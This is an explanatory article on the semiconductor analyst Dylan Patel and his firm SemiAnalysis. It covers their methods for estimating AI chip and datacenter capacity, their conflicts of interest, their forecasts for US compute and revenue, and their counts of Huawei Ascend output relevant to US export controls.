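# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on AI chips, datacenters and gaps in US export controls

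## Who Dylan Patel is and how SemiAnalysis gets and sells its figures

Dylan Patel is an American semiconductor analyst who founded and runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimates how many AI chips exist, who has them, what they cost and how much electricity they use. Companies publish few of these numbers. People who work on AI risk and governance want them because computing power is one of the few inputs to advanced AI that outsiders can count, and because judging US export controls on chips requires some idea of how much computing power China has. Patel also argues publicly about what the numbers imply. In August 2026, he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else.

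### From hardware forums to a research firm

Patel learned about chips on the internet and has no degree in semiconductors. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview, he says he started moderating hardware forums at 12 and used to argue there about Nvidia's profit margins as much as about its graphics chips. At the University of Georgia he studied data analytics, risk management and legal studies, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), a Chinese financial outlet's summary of a profile in the American technology publication The Information. He then spent two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. In 2020 someone he was arguing with online revealed the name behind his anonymous account. He stopped posting for about three weeks, then started a blog, SemiAnalysis, under his own name, and consulting work followed.

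The best growth figures date from April 2026. Wallstreetcn reports that SemiAnalysis had more than 250,000 newsletter subscribers and 85 staff in 11 countries. Most subscribers pay nothing, and a minority pay $500 a year. SemiAnalysis expected revenue of more than $100 million for 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. That is a private company's own forecast, and Patel neither confirmed nor denied the $100 million rumour when a Sequoia partner asked him about it.

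Two pieces from 2023 made Patel known outside the chip industry. In May he published a leaked Google memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which was already circulating on the chat service Discord. Patel confirmed with insiders that it was genuine. The memo, by a Google researcher, argued that outsiders using openly available models were catching up at very low cost, so neither company had a lasting advantage, or "moat" in investors' slang. SemiAnalysis added a note disagreeing with the memo.

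In the second piece, an August essay, Patel and his colleague Daniel Nishball came close to the opposite conclusion. They divided the field into a few "GPU-rich" companies, with tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips each, and the "GPU-poor", meaning everyone else. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) They forecast that Google would soon have far more computing power than OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked in reply that Google had got SemiAnalysis to publish its internal marketing and recruiting chart. Altman didn't identify any wrong numbers, but his joke raises a fair question about who supplied the inputs for any SemiAnalysis estimate and what they stood to gain.

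### What an accelerator is, and what the US restricts

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, or multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators.

Manufacture starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. A factory, such as one of TSMC's in Taiwan, uses lithography, etching and deposition machines to print many copies of the processor's circuit on the wafer, then cuts it into separate pieces called dies. The factory's "process node", a label such as 7nm, indicates roughly how densely it can pack transistors, with smaller labels meaning denser. Meanwhile a memory company (mainly SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron) stacks memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which feeds data to the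 processor fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing computing capacity, has one processor die and five working memory stacks. A server typically holds eight H100s, and a large datacenter holds thousands of servers along with their network, cooling and power supply. A shortage at any stage limits the output of the whole chain.

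In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted both the finished chips and the machines that make them. Exporters now needed a licence to sell China any chip that crossed two lines at once. One was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was a score for computing speed:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

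The limit was 4,800. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could keep selling by slowing only the data link. In October 2023 the department dropped the link test, kept the 4,800 limit and added a test of the score divided by the area of the die, which covers smaller chips that are fast for their size. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make re-export harder. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, to fit under the new limits.

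The 2022 rules required American companies to get a licence before supplying machines to Chinese factories that make advanced memory, or processors at the 16nm or 14nm nodes or below. American citizens also needed a licence to help such factories. The 2023 revision added more types of machine. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the controls also cover some goods made abroad with American technology.

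In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in October 2024, Patel said the US could do a great deal at the wafer stage but very little about packaging, because most of the big packaging companies are in places where it cannot easily impose sanctions.

### How SemiAnalysis builds an estimate

The firm mostly works from the bottom up: it counts parts and multiplies. For accelerators the core of the sum is

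accelerators = wafers × whole dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

where yield is the share of dies that work. The analyst then checks whether there is enough memory and packaging capacity to finish that many, and takes the lowest of the three figures.

Some of these inputs are easy. A wafer has room for about 63 whole dies of the H100's size, 814 square millimetres, and anyone can work that out with a standard formula. Yield is much harder. A common approximation sets it at e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose the factory leaves one defect in every ten square centimetres. Then 44% of the dies are flawless, or 28 per wafer. With one defect in every twenty, the share is 67%, or 42 per wafer. So the same wafers give half as many chips again, and the whole difference comes from one number that factories keep secret. (In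 practice chipmakers rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged part, which gives the analyst something else to guess.)

SemiAnalysis calculates its figures from company accounts, trade data, equipment orders and published hardware specifications. The tools in its *Archive*, which give a fair idea of the data it uses, include a die yield calculator, a map of chip factories, an index of GPU prices and a monthly dashboard for Taiwan, where listed companies have to report their revenue every month.

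Datacenters provide a second way to estimate the same totals. Building permits and utility filings show how much power a site will have, and satellite images show how far construction has progressed. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, then 100 megawatts of computing load can run around 70,000 of them. When the counts from factories and datacenters differ widely, at least one assumption is wrong.

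Patel also relies on contacts. He says he goes to more than 40 conferences a year, from the big AI meetings to a Japanese chemicals conference with a few hundred people. He told Sequoia Capital that research papers never describe what factories are doing now, so he asks the people who work in them. They tell him, for example, that one company supplies another when neither has announced it, or what a chemical costs and how much of it a machine uses. His employees do the same. The networking analyst advertised for in SemiAnalysis' *Careers* would deal with engineers, industry partners and financial clients, and turn the information into both published articles and work for clients.

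SemiAnalysis puts the results into large models, and paying clients see much more of these than the public does. A free article usually gives the totals, a few charts and some of the reasoning. The firm sells access to the models alongside subscriptions, advice on retainer and one-off projects. *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, a profile of the firm by the conference organiser AI Engineer, describes one model that tracks chip production and another that forecasts datacenter power.

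Outsiders can check die sizes, memory per chip, permits, satellite pictures, reported revenue and, where the article shows its working, the arithmetic. InferenceX, the firm's benchmark of chip performance, is even more open because SemiAnalysis publishes the settings along with the results. But outsiders cannot check a yield figure that came from a conversation, or whether the person who supplied it had a reason to distort it. A supplier may well exaggerate its own share of an order, or a rival's delays. SemiAnalysis probably relies a good deal on this private evidence for the numbers that matter most in the argument over China, which are yields, stockpiles and memory supply.

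### Clients, investments and share prices

In an April 2026 profile, The Information described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. SemiAnalysis does not separate its reporting from its sales, as newspapers do with their reporters and advertising departments, and it criticises its clients in public, which consultancies rarely do. Wallstreetcn names Nvidia among the companies that buy its research, and Patel says every major company in the world pays for it.

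The Nvidia relationship is the best documented. Partway through the October 2024 recording, Patel left to take a call from "Colette", evidently Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief. The host joked that Nvidia was briefing him on its earnings. Patel said it was "not exactly that", and when he returned he described the call as background on two generations of chips and on margins. By Patel's account in The Information, Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it planned to present. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised him from the stage and showed the InferenceX benchmark results, which put Nvidia on top. Several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips, which he cites as proof that flattery does not work on him. The note is some evidence of that, but weaker evidence that he has avoided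 the subtler risk of coming to see the industry as his best-placed sources do. InferenceX also runs on more than $50 million of donated hardware, and the donors he listed to Sequoia Capital include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

Investors trade on what the firm writes, though its effect on prices is hard to isolate. On a Friday in February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Micron's newest memory, HBM4, was too slow for Nvidia, so it did not expect Micron to supply any for the first year of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Micron's shares fell 2.8% the following Monday, but Dow Jones' *Micron’s Stock Falls on Fears About Nvidia’s New Chips* points out that news of Samsung starting mass production had arrived on Sunday. An analyst at the bank Mizuho dismissed the coverage of Micron as "moronic", and a Korean newspaper still put Micron's share of the Rubin memory supply at a fifth.

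SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* restricts staff from trading hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, as well as any others that feature prominently in a recent or planned article. The version on the firm's main website also requires advance approval for every personal trade. Staff take yearly training in how to handle material non-public information, which is a risk because the firm collects facts companies have not announced. SemiAnalysis issues no share ratings or price targets. It does not belong to FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, but says it meets FINRA's standards for research, and a qualified supervisor reviews its reports for institutional investors before publication. That review does not cover the newsletter, which is what most policy readers see.

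Neither version mentions stakes in private companies, of which Patel holds about 20. Wei Zhou, a former employee, alleges in a lawsuit that Patel set up a vehicle to raise money for the cloud company Fluidstack, then asked him to put internal information about the company into SemiAnalysis research and fired him when he refused. Patel's counterclaim says he fired Zhou for misconduct, including rudeness to colleagues and coming to work drunk. According to Wallstreetcn, several clients then called to ask how the firm handles their information, and SemiAnalysis planned to commission an outside report to reassure them. Fluidstack has a gold rating in the firm's ranking of cloud providers. Patel responds that Prime Intellect, another company he has invested in, got only bronze. That is a reasonable point, but one low rating doesn't show what happened with Fluidstack.

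Since June 2026 the firm has also been a partner in two exchange-traded funds managed by Tema. Tema ETFs' *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)* (2026) announced them "in partnership with SemiAnalysis", with a fee of 0.75% a year each, but did not give the financial terms between the two companies. The photonics fund later put 12.06% of its assets into Anthropic, whose computing capacity SemiAnalysis estimates. ETFRC's *Tema Memory ETF* lists 15.3% of the memory fund in Micron, the subject of that February report, and 6.2% in CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. These holdings are small, since the whole fund held about $50 million, but CXMT also bears on Patel's research on Huawei. That research treats HBM as a possible limit on how many accelerators China can build, as AI Engineer's *Dylan Patel* notes, and China is counting on CXMT to supply it.

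## Estimates of American AI models, clusters and electricity

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training cost. Four months later, Patel and Wong (2023) gave figures for both in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, citing "many sources" that they did not name. Most of the article was paywalled, but The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported a day later that the details were already on Twitter and Pastebin.

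### Reconstructing GPT-4

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Patel and Wong estimate that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The model uses about 55 billion of these for every token. The rest are divided into 16 blocks, or "experts", of about 111 billion each, and the model sends each token through only two of them. It therefore uses roughly 280 billion parameters per token.

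The reason for this design is memory speed. To write a token, the chips have to fetch every parameter they use. A server with eight H100s can read about 24 trillion bytes a second. If a model had a trillion parameters, stored each in one byte and used all of them for every token, no user could get more than 24 tokens a second. Patel and Wong thought a product needed about 33 to keep up with the fastest readers. A model that uses only a sixth of its parameters per token can be much larger and still answer quickly.

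For training, they reported 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips (the generation before the H100) running for 90 to 100 days. The chips achieved only 32% to 36% of their rated speed, partly because frequent failures forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP a second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. With the middle of each range, the sum is

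25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second × 0.34 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

which is close to the published 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another common method allows six operations per active parameter per token, and 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion also gives 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That's less reassuring than it looks. Patel and Wong may have worked out the chips' utilisation from the token count, in which case the two sums are really one.

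Training GPT-4 on 25,000 chips for 95 days would take 57 million chip-hours, or $57 million at the assumed price of $1 an hour. The article gives $63 million, slightly more than even 100 days would cost, so it must have rounded something. The assumed price affects the estimate more than the rounding does. *The AI Brick Wall*, which SemiAnalysis published in January 2023, had used $1.50 an hour for the same chip, which would bring the cost to $86 million. Both estimates cover the rent for one successful run and leave out experiments, failed runs, data and staff. In October 2024 Patel said GPT-4 had cost about $500 million, but he didn't explain what he was now including.

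Much of the corroboration came before the article. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder quoted Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software project PyTorch, as having heard the same. Their total matches the one SemiAnalysis gave, but with a different number of experts. *GPT-4*, a fact sheet on the website LifeArchitect, also cites a Semafor report, based on eight people familiar with the company, that put the model at one trillion parameters. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing, uses 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4's training in *Compute-intensive models*. This is so close to the SemiAnalysis figure that it is probably not independent of it. It seems reasonable to trust the leak on the rough scale of the training run, but less so on the model's internal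 design.

SemiAnalysis also estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT cost OpenAI about $694,000 a day to run, or 0.36 cents a question. That estimate is out of date because OpenAI has since changed both the models and the chips.

### What Patel forecast in October 2024

Patel and Wong argued that training costs hardly mattered to companies of this size, and that these companies would soon build supercomputers worth over $100 billion. By October 2024 Patel was estimating when such supercomputers would be built and how many megawatts they would need.

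The 1.4 kilowatts allowed for each H100 is the top of Patel's range. The chip draws 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and he puts the total at 1.2 to 1.4, so 100,000 H100s need about 120 to 140 megawatts. Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans* lists 300 megawatts and 230,000 GPUs for Colossus 1, xAI's datacenter in Memphis, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. The power needed per chip depends on the building. Patel said the big cloud companies lose about a tenth of their power before it reaches the chips, while a converted cryptocurrency site in Texas with 300 megawatts would deliver only 180 to 200 to them. Someone who knew only the site's total power could overestimate the number of chips there by nearly half.

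Patel estimated that electricity makes up only about 10% of a cluster's cost over several years, with about 80% going to servers and 10% to the datacenter. He put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, before the cost of capital. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 1.4 kilowatts costs 14 cents an hour, which is consistent with his 10% share for power. That small share also explains why he dismissed the idea of running clusters on solar power by day and switching them off at night. Leaving a cluster idle for eight hours a day would save about 3% of its cost but lose a third of its output. How soon a site can get power matters much more to a builder than the price of that power.

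He then made four forecasts, three of which have now come due.

**The largest cluster in 2025.** Patel expected the largest cluster to have 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs, each two or three times as fast as an H100. He called that a million H100-equivalents, meaning the theoretical computing speed of a million H100s, and left open whether they would be at one site or several. For a single site this was much too high. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site at the end of 2025, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch also lists four sites that OpenAI was using, alone or with Microsoft, with about 980,000 in total. So Patel was nearly right about the amount of hardware, though these figures don't show whether the four sites ever worked as one cluster. He thought Microsoft and OpenAI had solved the problem of training across sites, because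 Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals for fibre links between them, but he didn't know how much efficiency they would lose.

**A one-gigawatt site in 2026.** This has probably happened, though Patel expected the site to be Microsoft's and it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas at 824. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle could easily be at 800 megawatts. However, these figures cover only the computing hardware, and adding Epoch's usual allowances for cooling and other losses would put all three sites near or above a gigawatt.

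The order of the sites is much less certain than their size. Another Epoch AI page ranks Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

**OpenAI's fundraising.** Patel thought OpenAI would raise $50 billion to $100 billion by early 2025, and said it could not pay for its planned clusters otherwise. OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. The larger sum came a year late, when OpenAI announced $110 billion shortly before Patel returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The clusters were still built in the meantime because Microsoft, Oracle and others took on the cost and risk. Patel had seen that Microsoft was doing this, but he underestimated how long it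 could continue.

Dylan Patel predicted **a model trained with 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP by 2028 or 2029**. On air, the host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), called this six orders of magnitude more than GPT-4, then 100,000 times more, and Dylan Patel agreed. It is about 50,000 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 4.7 orders of magnitude more. Dylan Patel was counting all the computing that goes into a model, including generating training data and refining the model afterwards. Companies rarely publish those amounts, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether he was right.

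Recent growth in training compute makes the forecast more plausible. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, used 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which implies growth of about five times a year since GPT-4. At that rate, training compute would reach 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP around the end of 2029.

The trouble is what it would take to keep that up. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate a 10<sup>30</sup> run would occupy Fairwater for about 17 years, or 17 Fairwaters for one year. The largest single site has been growing at only a little over three times a year, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer. xAI built the first Colossus in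 122 days, whereas Meta's Hyperion was expected to take four or five years. (Newer chips can also do less precise arithmetic much faster, and counting those operations would help Patel's forecast.)

### Revenue and shortages in 2026

By August 2026 the fundraising worried Patel less, because the AI companies had started to earn money. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he estimated that each of the two companies had begun the year with about two gigawatts and would end it with more than five. That growth is roughly a third of all the capacity added worldwide in 2026, and he expected the share to be 40% to 50% in 2027. He put capital spending on AI in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion. The Next Web's *AI’s power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* gives about $725 billion for the four largest cloud companies alone.

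His explanation is based on revenue per megawatt. Renting a megawatt of chips for a year costs $10 million to $15 million. That fits his older figures, in which a megawatt runs about 700 H100s that cost $2 an hour each, or $12.5 million a year in total. OpenAI lost money on GPT-4 even before counting the cost of training. Now, Patel says, Anthropic earns as much as $50 million from a megawatt of chips serving customers, and can spend the difference on training or on outbidding others for more chips.

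The margin is thinner across the whole company. Patel says that only about 40% of a lab's computing serves customers, while 50% goes to research and 10% to developing the actual models. If the $50 million applies only to that 40%, the average across all computing is $20 million per megawatt, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. This fits with Patel's account that Anthropic became profitable only in the second quarter of 2026. He expects the labs to move even more of their capacity to research. Even so, the first stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model took under 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of what the company had. Nobody yet devotes anywhere near enough computing to one model to reach 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.

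There may also be more than two winners. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* notes that Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models and earn the same revenue per megawatt without paying to train them.

Either Patel has changed his mind about what is in shortest supply or the shortage has moved. In October 2024 he expected datacenters to be the main limit for two years, with chip factories taking over in 2026 or 2027. By March 2026 he thought memory would be a problem but American power would not. Kandek's (2026) summary of that episode reports that HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, that new memory factories take about two years to build, and that about a third of the big technology companies' capital spending was going on memory. In August Patel added that suppliers of substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit, were also raising prices quickly.

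The host asked Patel why money didn't fix this. By the host's estimate, $6 billion spent on factories could produce a gigawatt of chips every year, and each gigawatt could earn around $100 billion a year. Patel replied that the signal takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. The most advanced factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Zeiss had only recently accepted that it must supply enough mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030.

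Not everyone agrees that power has stopped being the problem. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, says electricity has replaced chips as the binding constraint. Both views can be true, because America may be able to generate enough power overall while a company still waits years for a substation at a particular site. Patel made that distinction in 2024, and he now says local bans and moratoriums on datacenters could also slow construction.

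### Whether the spending is a bubble

The most serious argument that it is starts with the debt. Patel's firm expects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, $5 trillion of it borrowed. In *The 4 Trillion Dollar AI Data Center Debt Wave*, Tunguz calculates that interest on $4 trillion at 6.5% to 7.5% would be $260 billion to $300 billion a year. Lenders usually want operating profits of about three times the interest, which at normal cloud and AI margins would require $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion of AI revenue a year. For Patel's $5 trillion, the required revenue would be $1.5 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year. He expects the labs to take in hundreds of billions next year.

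Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, argues that AI chips stay economically useful for three years or less, so companies that spread their cost over five years are overstating their profits. Patel laid out the logic of this argument in March 2026. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour in 2024, newer chips should push the price down to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Assuming $1.50 in 2025 and no further fall after 2027, the five-year average is about $1.20 an hour, less than the $1.40 an hour it costs to own and run the chip. On this argument, the lenders would be relying on collateral that loses its value before the loan is repaid.

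Patel says this hasn't happened. Some AI labs had recently signed two- or three-year deals for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. He argues that when chips are scarce, their price depends on what people can earn with them, and an H100 now produces more tokens of a much better model than it did in 2023. The episode's headline, that an H100 is "worth more today than 3 years ago", is true only in that sense. In October 2024 Patel said that the rental price of an H100 had been $3 or $4 an hour the year before and had since fallen to $2.15 or less. So the price fell much as Burry would predict, then rose again.

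Patel concedes that the price of older chips would collapse if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest one. So the dispute is largely about whether the shortage will last as long as the loans. By Patel's numbers, if the two labs had 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, used 40% of it for customers and still earned $50 billion per gigawatt, they would take in $2 trillion a year and cover the debt comfortably. With half the capacity they would not, and he calls 100 gigawatts a very aggressive goal.

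In an October 2024 debate, Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, warned that everything depended on the next generation of models being good, and that the optics industry had never recovered from the telecoms bust of the early 2000s. Patel replied with a defence that no longer holds: unlike in the 1990s, very profitable companies were paying for AI out of their own earnings. "This is not debt financed yet," he said. He also compared the spending to Pascal's wager, since a technology company that invests too little might lose its place altogether. That is a good explanation of why executives keep spending, but it would apply equally in a bubble.

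Jon Y's test has so far supported Patel's view, as the models improved and revenue then grew. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, though this does not establish that the loans are safe. Patel expects heavy borrowing to raise interest rates for everyone else, and he guesses that Meta, which has recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, would willingly pay 8%.

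### Measuring chips with InferenceX

Revenue per megawatt depends partly on how many tokens the chips can produce. SemiAnalysis measures this directly with a benchmark for inference, which means running a finished model for users. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) launched the benchmark in October 2025, and the firm renamed it InferenceX the following February.

The main chart plots the speed each user gets, in tokens per second, against the total output per chip. Raising one lowers the other, for the same reason that shaped GPT-4. Fetching parameters from memory is slow, but once a chip has fetched them, it can apply them to many users' requests together. A chip might give a single user 100 tokens a second, or give 50 users 40 each. The second arrangement is slower for each user but produces 2,000 tokens a second in total. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost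 about $5.60 the first way and $0.28 the second.

Each chip therefore gets a curve, with one point for each configuration. The curves of two chips can cross, so a claim that one chip is "three times faster" means little without a stated speed per user. A newer test, AgentX, imitates AI coding agents by replaying the timing, length and structure of recorded coding sessions with artificial text in place of the original.

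SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes how readers can check its results. The firm publishes its settings and links every point on the chart to the public log of the run that produced it, so anyone with the same chips can repeat the test. Checking the GPT-4 figures would require OpenAI's records, and the 10<sup>30</sup> forecast can't be checked until 2029.

Hardware suppliers still support the benchmark. Besides the donors Patel has named elsewhere, SemiAnalysis thanks Nvidia for access to its GB200 and B200 chips, along with cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Crusoe that rent out Nvidia hardware. Nvidia also maintains the open-source program that generates the AgentX workload. Because the code is public, a rival such as AMD can check it for bias and complain. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe the benchmark as "widely reproduced, validated and/or supported",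 without distinguishing people who have repeated the tests from people who have only endorsed them.

The cost figures are also less certain than the speeds, because SemiAnalysis has to assume what a chip costs to own or rent to convert tokens per second into dollars per million tokens. The benchmark otherwise avoids this kind of estimate. Readers who disagree with the assumed prices can use their own.

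## Counts of the AI chips available to China

In the October 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked what Xi Jinping should do if he decided that bigger training runs would lead to more powerful AI. Patel thought Xi should pool the country's chips. By Patel's count, China was receiving more than a million Nvidia GPUs a year, mostly H20s bought legally, and had about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs. But these chips were scattered. American labs were training on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, while the best Chinese models seemed to come from a company with 10,000 to 16,000. Patel argued that if the government put all the chips in one place, China could give a single model as much computing power as any one American lab could in 2025 and 2026.

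He didn't expect a lack of electricity to hold China back. About 10 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining had once run near the Three Gorges Dam, he said, and China could convert a 5-gigawatt aluminium smelter without outsiders noticing. This part of the argument has held up, though chips are much harder for China to get than electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese datacenters of all kinds and reports that builders there routinely finish a 100-megawatt datacenter in under a year.

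Jon Y of Asianometry replied that a central project would have a single point of failure. The government might put "an idiot bureaucrat at the top", and one enormous cluster would be an obvious target for sabotage. Patel partly agreed, saying that fewer teams would be free to try their own ideas, which is how labs learn to get more out of each chip. The state might also crush companies like DeepSeek that had done well without its help. He saw a trade-off between these losses and the gains from scale.

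Patel's count of chips also makes China's computing power look greater than it is. The H20's score under the export rules is 15% of the H100's, so a million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s. He said that foreign chips alone could train a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model by 2026. At the 34% utilisation assumed for GPT-4, a million H20s would need about 230 days to train one. That is feasible, but it would use all of a year's legal imports for that time. The run would be about twice the size of Grok-3's.

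### What SMIC could make

Patel then estimated what China could produce for itself. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, had 45 to 50 advanced lithography machines in Shanghai. He thought these could process as many as 60,000 wafers a month, but some of that capacity went to the older 14nm node. He put 7nm output at 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month, with 50 to 80 good dies on each:

25,000 × 50 = 1.25 million dies a month

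35,000 × 80 = 2.8 million dies a month

That is 15 million to 34 million dies a year. The top of the range is too high for the chips Huawei was making. Epoch AI puts each die in the 910C at about 665 square millimetres, and only about 80 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer. Getting 80 good dies from a wafer would require a perfect yield, but Patel himself described SMIC's yields as bad. Jon Y explained that yields suffer because small losses multiply over a thousand or more steps. If each of a thousand steps goes right 99.9% of the time, 37% of the dies survive. SMIC would then get about 30 good dies per wafer, or 9 million to 13 million a year.

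Even the lower figure is a maximum, because it assumes that SMIC makes only AI chips, while most of the wafers went to phones. Patel said Huawei had shipped 60 million phones with SMIC's chips the year before, and the 600,000 910Bs would be only 4% of 15 million dies.

SMIC had a good commercial reason for this, because a defect rate that ruins 60% of the large Ascend dies would ruin only about 13% of one-square-centimetre phone chips. The government could order SMIC to make Ascends anyway, which is why Patel thought the ceiling mattered.

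### Dies and memory

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published the following September, gives a much more detailed account. It starts with the more than 2.9 million dies made in Taiwan that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, in breach of the export controls. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) had already calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that these would make 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two.

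Patel and his colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those shipments need about two million dies. The stock of dies from Taiwan, which an estimate based on SMIC's wafers would leave out, could have covered both years on its own.

The official American figure was far lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. He was talking about production capacity, so he may have left out the stockpiled dies, which would explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 800,000, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's.

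Patel and colleagues expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every die needs, to limit China's production of AI chips. They estimated that China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung before a US ban took full effect at the end of 2024. A 910C takes about eight stacks, so this would be enough for 1.6 million chips. They no longer considered SMIC the constraint. They expected it to have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and fewer than half of those could supply millions of Ascend dies a year.

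Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million. They concluded that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

By their own numbers, though, the foreign HBM should have lasted into 2026. If all 1.3 million Ascends shipped in the two years used eight stacks each, they used 10.5 million stacks. That leaves 2.5 million for 2026, enough for another 310,000 910Cs. Other Chinese chipmakers may have taken those stacks, or packaging plants may have ruined them. Even if Huawei had them all, the total for 2026 would be only 560,000 to 610,000 chips, so the forecast of a fall from 805,000 did not depend on the stockpile running out.

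### What happened in 2026

Huawei's output seems to have nearly doubled. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the same number that Huawei expected to ship according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI divides them by the memory they use:

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
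| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

HBM was scarce. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted, but Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers, so the two figures are not independent. Huawei's designs are better evidence, since the company would be unlikely to build half of its AI chips without HBM if it had plenty.

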